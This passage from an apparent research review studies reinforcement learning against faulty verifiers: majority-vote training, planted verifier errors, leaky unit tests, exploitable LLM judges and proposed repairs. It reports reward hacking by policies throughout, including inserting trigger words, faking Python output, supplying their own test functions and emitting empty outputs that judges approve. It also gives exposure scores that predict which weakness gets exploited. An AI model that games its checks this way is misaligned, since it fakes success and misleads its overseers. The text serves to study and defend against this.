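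The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case either. It treats each question separately and assumes that the initial majority answer keeps its majority, but 0 was presumably not the initial majority answer to the sucrose problem. A default answer can spread between questions because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Hwang and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect by training on 64 multiple-choice questions together. The initial majority answer won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% when each question had its own run, and the overall frequencies of the answer letters shifted as the researchers had predicted from a simulation.

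In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the general-purpose Qwen and Llama models collapsed under majority voting, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had much more mathematical text in its training data, improved on both mathematics and science. A Llama model also improved under majority voting after further training on mathematical text and worked solutions, which suggests that a model's strength before majority voting begins matters more than its family.

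### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on majority votes sometimes corrects a wrong majority on a question outside the training set, which it could never do if it only amplified each question's most common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how questions in a batch combine. Each training step adds up the gradients from all the questions in the batch, where a gradient is the direction in which one question would move the model's parameters. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own question, and matters only if many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

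To see how the errors can cancel, take $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ with an average pairwise alignment of $\bar\rho$, which is 1 if they all coincide and about zero if they are unrelated. The length of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\bigr)}$$

Suppose the majority is wrong on 64 of the 256 questions in a batch. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 between the gradients that correct labels produce. At that alignment, 256 gradients of length 1 add up to a length of about 41. The error on each of the 64 questions is the difference between the gradient from the vote and the gradient from the correct label. If these errors also have length 1 but are unrelated, they add up to a length of only 8. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to 64 and outweigh the correct signal.

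On Qwen3-4B at the start of training, the measured errors were nearly unrelated, with an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. Across five models from two families, the expected update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the one from correct answers, within the margin of error. In the first batch of one training run, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still raised the chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

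They also compared different kinds of error on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B. In the table, an agreement of 1 means that the reward moves the model in the same direction as the answer key, and a negative number means that it moves the model away. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- |
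| Answer key, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, flipped according to length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Answer key, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.96 |

The length-based flips penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, so every error favored shorter responses. Random flips at the same 20.4% error rate left the direction intact, while the length-based flips nearly destroyed it. The reward in the last row is the closest to that of an external verifier with prior-driven approval, because on every question it is proportional to how common the answer is. The shortfall is small but statistically clear, and it could add up over hundreds of steps because the reward favors the same kind of answer each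 time.

Before training, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training with majority voting on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce. On all 500 problems, training with correct answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with majority voting raised it only to 77.2%. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 26.2 and 23.7 percentage points respectively. Training with majority voting mostly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would already have given by vote.

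It is less clear what a model learns from the shared direction. It may learn general habits, such as finishing a solution in the required format, which a vote rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and its scores on two mathematics competitions still improved. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness.

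### When the errors stop canceling

Wilson and colleagues' explanation requires that the errors not share a direction and that the batch be large enough for the correct signal to dominate, which for Qwen3-4B meant more than about 50 questions. The questions should be varied and new, because errors can accumulate when questions repeat. The labels should also come from the current policy, because labels from the original model were nearly as accurate but delivered much less of the correct update. This seems to conflict with Shafayat and colleagues' success with fixed labels, but fixed labels could be both weaker and safer.

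The boxed 0 violates the first condition completely. Once 0 wins the vote on many unrelated questions, the wrong labels all train the policy to write 0, and a larger batch only adds more of them. Wilson and colleagues followed their runs for only 20 steps, whereas the other runs collapsed after several hundred. They also found that errors from successive steps were slightly aligned and already accumulating a little faster than expected by chance. Their results explain the early gains well but don't show that the gains last.

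Tasks with few possible answers may meet the first condition less often. In the factory, every wrong majority on a defective part would be "no defect", so the errors would probably share a direction from the start. Wilson and colleagues measured only mathematics problems, where wrong answers tend to differ from question to question.

One way to keep errors from reinforcing themselves is to take the votes from another model. In *Co-RL*, two models train together, and each one's majority answer becomes the label for the other. Yang and colleagues report that this stayed stable in a comparison where a model training on its own votes collapsed, and that models from different families shared fewer errors before training. Two models that both answered 0 to everything would still earn full reward unless something outside them, such as a checked proof, restricted the vote. Pairing makes that outcome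 harder to reach because both models would have to drift toward the same default answer.

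## Training runs against faulty external verifiers

An external verifier, such as a test suite or a separate judge model, applies the same standard as the policy changes, but the policy can still learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier approves. The damage depends on which wrong answers it approves.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly. They planted one kind of error at a time in the program and trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on fresh problems. The table shows the percentage of the trained models' answers that were right.

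| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Makes no errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Approves half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula style | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
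| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory based on Youden's J predicts, because right answers still received higher rewards on average. But a delay can reduce final performance when the training budget is fixed. After 500 steps, OLMo was 13.5 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting right answers written in one formula style did almost no harm, because the policies learned to use another.

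Learning plateaued when the verifier approved near misses. Once it approved nearly every answer, the groups provided almost no training signal. Some of the earlier improvement may have been only sharpening, since the untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right at a lower sampling temperature, which favors its more probable tokens.

Either keyword guaranteed approval, but their effects were very different. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before a mostly correct calculation, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output, so they lost the ability to do the sums.

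### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of sampled answers that contain a trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same questions, and negative if they tend to be worse.

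To test the idea, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
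| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering. A rarer trigger with a negative advantage gradually disappeared, probably because correct answers were more common at the start and gained probability faster. Triggers with a positive advantage became more common along with correct work, and training plateaued once nearly every answer contained them.

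In prior-driven approval, the trigger is the usual answer itself. Its conditional advantage is probably positive on average because usual answers are usually right. In the factory, policy B is right 85% of the time on every part, so a perfect verifier would give its right answers an advantage of +0.42 and its wrong answers −2.38. Policy B gives the usual answer, "no defect", 71 times, and 68 of those answers are right, so their average advantage is +0.30. Its 29 "defect" answers average −0.74.

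By this reasoning, a verifier that always approves the answer "no defect" should cause accuracy to plateau at the base rate of 80% rather than collapse to zero. This extrapolates from Egashira and colleagues' results, since they tested words and phrases rather than final answers. But it suggests that the damage from approving likely answers may be much harder to notice than the damage when a policy stops answering.

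### A smaller error that did more damage

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The one-sided verifier approves strictly fewer wrong answers, so its false-positive rate starts lower, but it led to worse policies than the symmetric one, especially for OLMo. In both cases the false-positive rate rose close to 1.

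The likely reason is that a one-sided verifier error rewards a policy for aiming away from the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's estimates are usually off by a few units. If the verifier accepts everything from 90 to 110, the safest target is 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105. A verifier that approves likely answers is one-sided in a similar way, because it accepts errors toward the usual answer but not errors away from it.

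Training against a faulty verifier may do more harm to a policy that starts out better. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the near-miss experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions, accuracy fell during training at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so it learned nothing from being rewarded for near misses.

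### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

How often a verifier approves the trigger matters too. When the "python" error occurred on only half of the answers containing the word, neither policy exploited it. Lyu and colleagues combine this rate with the trigger's frequency in a single exposure score:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{propensity}\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of a given string. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that string, and $N$ is the number of responses per training step, here 256. Exposure is therefore how many times per step training would initially reward the string.

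Lyu and colleagues tested the score with the 14 meaningless strings from their audit and real judges whose weaknesses nobody had planted. On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for any of them to spread within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each string at a chosen rate before reinforcement learning.

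The 36 main runs used seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the policy came to exploit at least one string, and the first string it exploited always had the highest exposure. That string had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only 2.

In six further runs, they seeded only two strings, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors favored different strings. In one of these runs, the judge approved a bare claim of correctness 61% of the time and a fake explanation 90% of the time. But the policy produced the bare claim in 2.1% of its responses and the fake explanation in only 0.6%, so their exposures were 3.3 and 1.35. The policy exploited the bare claim, as exposure predicted, and exposure also predicted the exploited string in the other five runs.

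Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, with twice the exposure halving the time before it began. It did not predict what happened afterwards. In several runs, the first string was later replaced by one that the judge approved more often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard questions, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. On a hard question, an approved string was often one of very few approved answers in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy question, where the judge approved most of the other answers too.

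### What exposure implies for common wrong answers

A common wrong answer has a high propensity before any fine-tuning. If a policy gives the same wrong answer to a hard question 30% of the time, even a modest false-positive rate could result in high exposure. In one of the two-string runs, a lone opening brace spread with a propensity of 2.5% and a false-positive rate of 69%. A wrong answer given 30% of the time would have the same exposure if the judge approved it only 6% of the time.

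That figure is too low to be realistic, because an answer gains probability only if the judge approves it more often than the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes this into account, where $q_0$ is the judge's approval rate for the starting policy's answers overall:

$$\text{propensity}\times\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

In the run with the brace, $q_0$ was about 0.22. By this score, the common wrong answer would match the brace at a false-positive rate of about 25%, still far below 69%.

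Lyu and colleagues did not test this inference. They used a single small policy and only meaningless strings, which they had made more frequent by fine-tuning. A brace is also the same string on every question, so a policy that learns it on one question can use it on all the others. Common wrong answers to mathematics problems differ from question to question, which should slow their spread. The inference is stronger for tasks with few possible answers, such as labeling parts.

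### Leaky unit tests

Programming tests are a naturally occurring case of a faulty verifier. The wrong answers they approve are genuine attempts to solve the task that the policy already makes, and the damage from approving them was small. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Some runs rewarded a program for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a newer set of about 105 per task. The setup was otherwise the same, with five 400-step runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for each set of tests.

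Policies trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the newer tests. On held-out tasks, where the newer tests graded both groups, they scored only 0.20 points worse. The difference could plausibly be as large as 0.75 points, but not much larger. Training with either set of tests improved scores on held-out MBPP tasks by only about 2 to 3 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. The result therefore rules out serious damage but not a noticeable slowdown.

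The models' exposure to false positives during training could have led to a worse outcome than it did. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time, and the models were already writing programs with the same characteristic wrong outputs before training. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the newer tests, so only false positives received positive advantage.

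One reason the errors didn't spread may be that they had little in common. In the largest cluster of similar errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single text to amplify. On tasks where an audit before training had found leaks, 45.9% of the approved programs were false positives, compared with only 2.1% on other tasks, so most tasks still rewarded correct programming. Similarly, wrong majority votes can cancel out across a large batch.

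Policies trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse on the held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, which may indicate damage limited to such tasks. But this comparison was exploratory, and in a second model family they did 1.39 points better.

### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

For mathematics, a developer can avoid most false positives by using a rule-based checker, but it will also reject some right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers on solutions from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers approved were right, but on the hardest dataset they recognized only about 78% of the right answers. The right answers they rejected were typically in a form the rules didn't cover, such as "180 minutes" when the reference answer was "3 hours".

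Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three verifiers. One was a rule-based checker alone, and the other two were hybrids in which a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best point.

| Verifier | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules plus an ordinary reasoning model | 57.3 |
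| Rules plus the same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 |

Training against the ordinary verifier added 2.3 points. Fine-tuning the verifier raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62% on a fixed set, but most of the training gain disappeared. The policy had learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the reward diverged from an independent judge's assessment near step 450. The scores in the table understate the harm because they were taken before it was at its worst.

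Lyu and colleagues later trained against the same two judges. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, as exposure predicted. In both studies, judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool.

The 2.3-point gain seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' finding that rejecting right answers in one format did almost no harm, but their models got around that error by changing how they wrote. A policy can't do this when the right answer is a long expression that the rules can't match in any natural form, so it learns nothing from the question. Huang and colleagues found that the gap persisted with more training, and that rule-based checkers missed more right answers from stronger models.

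None of this compares how rules and models treat common wrong answers. Huang and colleagues followed up by testing the verifiers with patterns such as empty characters and garbled text. The collapses under LLM judges that Gupta and Joshi survey are similar. In one experiment, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

### Runs that reward plausible wrong answers

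A few experiments reward plausible wrong answers by putting them in the answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a published set of mathematics problems in which wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had replaced the reference answers. They found that 16.4% of these answers were right or couldn't be ruled out, removed them, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

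The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on sets of competition problems, than the model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Yet its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. A developer who saw only the reward would have preferred this run. The difference in reward is probably exaggerated, because the training problems were ones the model had previously gotten wrong, so it rarely produced right answers.

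Gupta and Joshi classify these labels as errors that a policy can't exploit, partly because accuracy fell gradually as wrong labels became more common, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. That classification is hard to reconcile with the high reward. The errors do differ from those triggered by a keyword, since no single behavior triggers all of them.

Wrong labels that the model would rarely produce did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The two kinds of label differ in more than how common they are, so this result doesn't show that common wrong answers are less harmful. A model's own wrong answer often follows from mostly sound work in the right format, and rewarding it also reinforces that work, while a random label rewards only lucky guesses.

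Rahman and colleagues came closer to testing the modal answer by sampling 96 responses to each affected problem and using the most frequent wrong answer as the label. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models performed nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, while Llama models began to deteriorate at 50%. On mathematics problems, the Llama model's training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, so it seems to have learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

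These results look more reassuring than those of Zhu and Kang, who saw some loss even at 10%. Part of the difference may be that Rahman and colleagues used their automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong. If that checker sometimes rejected right answers, some of the replaced labels were still correct, which is the problem Zhu and Kang found in earlier work.

Neither study isolates the approval of likely answers as the cause of the damage. Replacing a correct reference answer with a common wrong one makes the verifier approve the wrong answer and reject the right one, and either change could lower accuracy. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that masking incorrect labels stabilized training on a model's own majority votes, but it has the same limitation.

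No run described here separates the two effects. Separating them would require a verifier that approves every right answer and one wrong answer per question. The wrong answer would be the policy's most common mistake in some runs and an equally plausible but rarer mistake in others. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task would suit this experiment well, because a program can compute the right answer to every sum and count the policy's mistakes.

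## Attempts to remove the advantage of likely answers

Likely answers are usually correct, so a repair that lowers their reward may also lower the reward for correct answers. Some repairs avoid this problem because they don't target likely answers. Retraining a judge on its false approvals, or giving a minority of judges a veto, makes grading stricter in general, and a regression on human labels corrects only a judge's average. Other repairs try to reduce what a policy gains by giving the likely answer, and these are more likely to lower the reward for correct answers too.

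### Removing questions that a model can guess

A developer can drop training questions whose answers are easy to guess. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes such a filter. A model answers each question up to eight times without reasoning, and the developers discard the question if any answer is right. They also leave out multiple-choice and true/false questions for the same reason, and proofs because they are hard to grade.

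If each guess is right with probability $g$, independently of the others, the filter drops the question with probability

$$1-(1-g)^8$$

This is 99.6% for a coin toss, 57% when $g$ is 10%, and 8% when $g$ is 1%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, shows that such filters are still in use. Reflection dropped web-search questions that a model could answer without searching. It also removed questions whose reference answers were unusually common, such as 0, 1 and π.

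These filters target lucky guesses, which even a perfect verifier would approve. Right answers without sound reasoning are fairly common. *ContextRL* (2026) trains models on questions about images. In one pass through its training data, a reward model flagged 8.9% of about 230,000 responses as having a right answer but faulty reasoning.

Filtering can remove a large share of the data. *SUREON* (2026), a dataset of questions about surgical videos, dropped the 62.2% of its 161,667 eligible training questions that guessers consistently answered from the text without the video. *FEVO* (2025) instead rewrote multiple-choice finance questions as open-ended ones, which keeps the subject matter. Removing the options may not always be necessary, since *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) found that training can work with only two options if the wrong one is plausible enough.

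In the factory example, the filter can make the rare answer the likely one. A guesser that always answers "no defect" is right about all 80 sound parts, so the filter removes them and leaves the 20 defective ones. A policy that always answers "defect" then gets full reward without inspecting anything. A developer could avoid this by also keeping 20 of the sound parts, so that no constant answer is right more than half the time. Symmetric evidence pairs do the same for fact-checkers. The risk is smaller for open-ended mathematics problems, where ruling out the usual answer doesn't reveal the right one.

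The filter also does not reduce prior-driven approval, and it can make the effects worse. It leaves only the 20 parts on which the factory verifier's J is −1, and removes the 80 sound parts, on which the verifier rewarded some right answers.

Another of Reflection's filters could also remove useful questions. It samples several answers to each question, finds the ones that recur, and drops the question if a model chooses a common alternative over the reference answer. This is a sensible way to find errors in an answer key. But if the model chooses the alternative only because it is common, the filter discards a question that could have trained the policy not to give that wrong answer.

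### Subtracting the prior

Suppose a verifier's reward is $c(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$, as in the earlier model of a reward for being common. Subtracting $\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$ would leave only correctness, but a developer has to estimate $\alpha$. If the estimate is too high by $\delta$, the corrected reward is

$$c(y)-\delta\ln\pi_0(y)$$

This reward favors rare answers. The earlier threshold now applies in reverse, so without a KL penalty, training favors a wrong answer over the right one if the wrong answer is more than $e^{1/\delta}$ times rarer (about 150 times at $\delta=0.2$). A language model can produce many answers that rare, so even a modest overcorrection could reward nonsense.

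Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid this danger by applying the subtraction only to the reference answer. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, and the method replaces that answer with the reference. It then computes $r$, the average probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer's tokens after this reasoning, and $r'$, the same average without any reasoning. The reward is

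$$\hat r=\mathrm{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1)$$

where clipping turns negative values into zero. If a policy's reasoning about a sound part raises the probability of "no defect" from 0.80 to 0.95, it earns 0.15. Reasoning that raises the probability of "defect" from 0.20 to 0.85 on a defective part earns 0.65. The reference is right in both cases, so the subtraction never favors a wrong answer, but it does leave less to earn when the right answer was already likely.

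Subtracting the baseline $r'$ would change nothing by itself under GRPO, because $r'$ is the same for every response to a question and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Any effect has to come from the clipping, or from how clipping interacts with the step that drops questions whose rewards vary little. When $r'$ is 0.80, the clipped reward can only range from 0 to 0.20, so the method is more likely to drop the question. The baseline therefore works partly by filtering out questions whose answers are easy to guess.

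Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Removing the baseline lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much further, to 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva, when the reward multiplied the token probabilities instead of averaging them. Across seven benchmarks, the full method averaged 53.6, compared with 52.6 for training with a rule-based verifier.

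*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar average-probability reward without the baseline. On short mathematics answers, it did slightly better than a reward for correctness when models gave their most probable answer. On long proofs, training shrank a Llama model's reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9. A clipped baseline might have prevented this, since skipping the reasoning would earn no reward. But reasoning that lowered the reference answer's probability would also earn no reward, so the model might still not have learned to reason usefully.

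### Correcting agreement for chance

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can pay reporters for agreeing with each other, but two reporters who always give the usual answer agree every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013 that economists call multi-task peer prediction. Each reporter handles several tasks. The mechanism pays them for agreeing on a shared task and charges them for agreeing across different tasks:

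$$S=P(\text{agree on the same task})-P(\text{agree on different tasks})$$

If the score is how often two inspectors agree on the same part minus how often they agree across different parts, two inspectors who say "no defect" about every part score 1 − 1 = 0. Two independent inspectors who are each right 85% of the time agree on the same part if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$. Each says "no defect" 71% of the time, so across different parts they agree with probability $0.71^2+0.29^2=0.588$. Their score is $0.745-0.588=0.157$.

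If $g$ is the share of sound parts and the inspectors' errors are independent, the score is also

$$S=2g(1-g)\,J_1J_2$$

Each inspector here has a J of 0.7, and $2\times0.8\times0.2\times0.7^2$ is again 0.157. An inspector with a J of zero earns nothing, whatever the base rate.

Shared errors defeat the mechanism because it can't tell them from shared knowledge. The table gives the scores for several pairs.

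| Pair of reporters | Agree on the same part | Agree on different parts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always say "no defect" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, each right 85% of the time | 0.745 | 0.588 | 0.157 |
| Both always right | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Two copies of one inspector who is right 85% of the time | 1 | 0.588 | 0.412 |
| Both say "defect" if a part is shiny, which half of them are | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

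The last pair scores highest even if shininess has nothing to do with defects. Two copies of an imperfect inspector also score higher than two perfect ones, because their extra "defect" reports make agreement across different parts less likely. This weakness is serious when the judges are language models, because models from different companies already share many of their errors.

Under majority voting, a policy can collapse into boxing 0 for every question. The mechanism would give this policy a score of zero, because its answers also match across questions. But majority voting can also lead a policy to settle on a different wrong answer for each question, and that policy would score close to 1.

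Common answers usually keep their advantage when they are true. Under this mechanism, an answer's expected reward is how often a peer gives it on this part, minus how often the peer gives it on other parts. For a sound part, "no defect" earns 0.85 − 0.71 = +0.14 and "defect" earns 0.15 − 0.29 = −0.14. But if a sound part is hard to inspect and the peer calls it sound only 65% of the time, "no defect" earns 0.65 − 0.71 = −0.06 and "defect" earns 0.35 − 0.29 = +0.06, so the correction for chance makes the reward favor the wrong answer.

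*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts a related mechanism to language models, both to evaluate and to train them. It scores an answer $A_s$ by how much it helps another model, the expert $j$, predict a different participant's answer $A_t$:

$$\ln P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P_j(A_t)$$

The score is zero if the expert already expected $A_t$ and learns nothing from $A_s$. The method can score open-ended answers, which rarely match word for word. But it has the same weakness, because when two participants share a misconception, one's answer predicts the other's well.

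### Letting a proof decide

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a complete training record, with every question, answer, verdict, probability and gradient, isn't enough to tell which approved answers are right. Training depends on correctness only through the verdicts, so the record would be the same whichever of the approved answers were wrong. A developer therefore needs a check from outside the training run to find shared errors.

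*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proof as that check. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Language models then translate the problem and the candidate into Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and try to prove the resulting statement. If Lean accepts a proof, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Testing only the candidate requires one verification per problem instead of one for each distinct answer.

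When a proof attempt fails, the answer may be wrong or the proof may just be hard to find. Chen and colleagues handle this case with a fallback reward called ResZero, which gives the majority answer a small penalty and bases the other answers' rewards on how popular they are among themselves. If five responses give answer A, two give B and one gives C, the rewards are about −0.002 for A, +0.108 for B and −0.204 for C. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about −0.03, +1.20 and −2.26.

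They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability. The table gives the average scores, including those of versions with other fallbacks.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
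| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

The full method matched training with an answer key, but ResZero's contribution is less clear. Rewarding the majority answer both when the proof succeeds and when it fails is the same as always rewarding it, so by the paper's formula the second and fourth rows should be identical. They differ by up to 7 points. If that gap comes from differences between runs, ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over no reward could have the same cause.

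Proof-checking treats common and rare answers alike, but the fallback doesn't. On the training problems, the Lean pipeline recognized 88.0% of right answers. In the other 12%, if the right answer is the majority answer, it gets almost nothing, while the most popular wrong answer gets a large positive advantage. Withholding the reward would be safer in such cases.

The pipeline also approved some wrong answers. Of the answers it approved, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for an LLM judge. The judge recognized 96.1% of the right answers, more than the pipeline did. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof, such as the translation into Lean. If the translated statement is wrong, a valid proof of it does not show that the answer to the original problem is right.

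### Auditing where false approvals pay most

In many domains, a reliable check exists but takes too many resources to run on every answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of these checks. A verifier that needs few resources grades every answer, and a strong verifier rechecks a fixed share of the answers it approves.

Their first rule is to start with the groups that have the fewest approvals. If the cheap verifier approves $k$ of the $K$ answers to a question, each approved answer has an advantage of

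$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16 answers, an approved answer has a normalized advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one approved, but 0.56 if twelve are approved. A false approval therefore does the most damage when few other answers are approved.

The second rule concerns the reward for a caught answer. If approved answers get 1 and rejected answers get 0, resetting a caught answer to 0 may leave every answer in a group with the same reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues give the caught answer −1 instead, which exactly reverses the advantages in a group where every approval was false.

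One test of the rules used programming problems that a policy could "pass" by supplying its own test function. About a quarter of the responses did this when the audits began. With a budget of one third of the approvals, auditing the groups with the fewest approvals first brought that share close to zero within about ten steps. When groups were audited in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, the share ended at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without audits. The random audits also used about twice as many checks, because the budget grows with the number of approvals. With a budget of one tenth, even auditing the groups with the fewest approvals first failed.

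The two rules would work well in the factory. If policy B labels each part eight times, the factory verifier approves an average of 6.8 labels on a sound part and 1.2 on a defective one. Auditing the parts with the fewest approvals first therefore targets the defective ones, and because only about 4% of all approvals are false, even a small audit budget could cover most of the false ones. If a defective part has one "no defect" label and seven "defect" labels, the audit lowers the reward for "no defect" to −1 and leaves the others at 0. The seven correct labels then have rewards above the group mean, so training reinforces them even though the verifier rejected them. On sound parts, "no defect" passes the audit and keeps its full reward, so the repair does not discount likely answers that are correct.

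Auditing the groups with the fewest approvals first works badly once a false answer is common. If a policy gives the same wrong answer seven times out of eight and the verifier approves it, that question is among the last audited. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when the reward for a caught answer was only reset to that of an ordinary failure. False approvals spread to groups with many approvals, and the groups with the fewest approvals no longer contained more false ones than random groups did.

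All of this assumes that the strong verifier is reliable, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A larger LLM judge with the same prior as the smaller one would confirm the smaller one's false approvals. The experiments also used programs that cheat on their tests, and these differ from programs with honest but common mistakes.

### Penalizing wrong guesses

A policy has every reason to guess if a wrong answer costs no more than saying "I don't know". A simple remedy is to pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the policy is right with probability $p$, answering pays $p-(1-p)\lambda$ on average, which is positive only when

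$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Equivalently, the break-even penalty is $\lambda=p/(1-p)$. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this threshold to a rule Chow published in 1970.

In the factory, a policy that never inspects the parts is right 80% of the time, so $\lambda$ has to be at least 4 to keep it from gaining reward by guessing. The table shows the total reward per 100 parts for three policies.

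| Policy | Perfect verifier, λ = 0 | Perfect verifier, λ = 1 | Perfect verifier, λ = 4 | Factory verifier, λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
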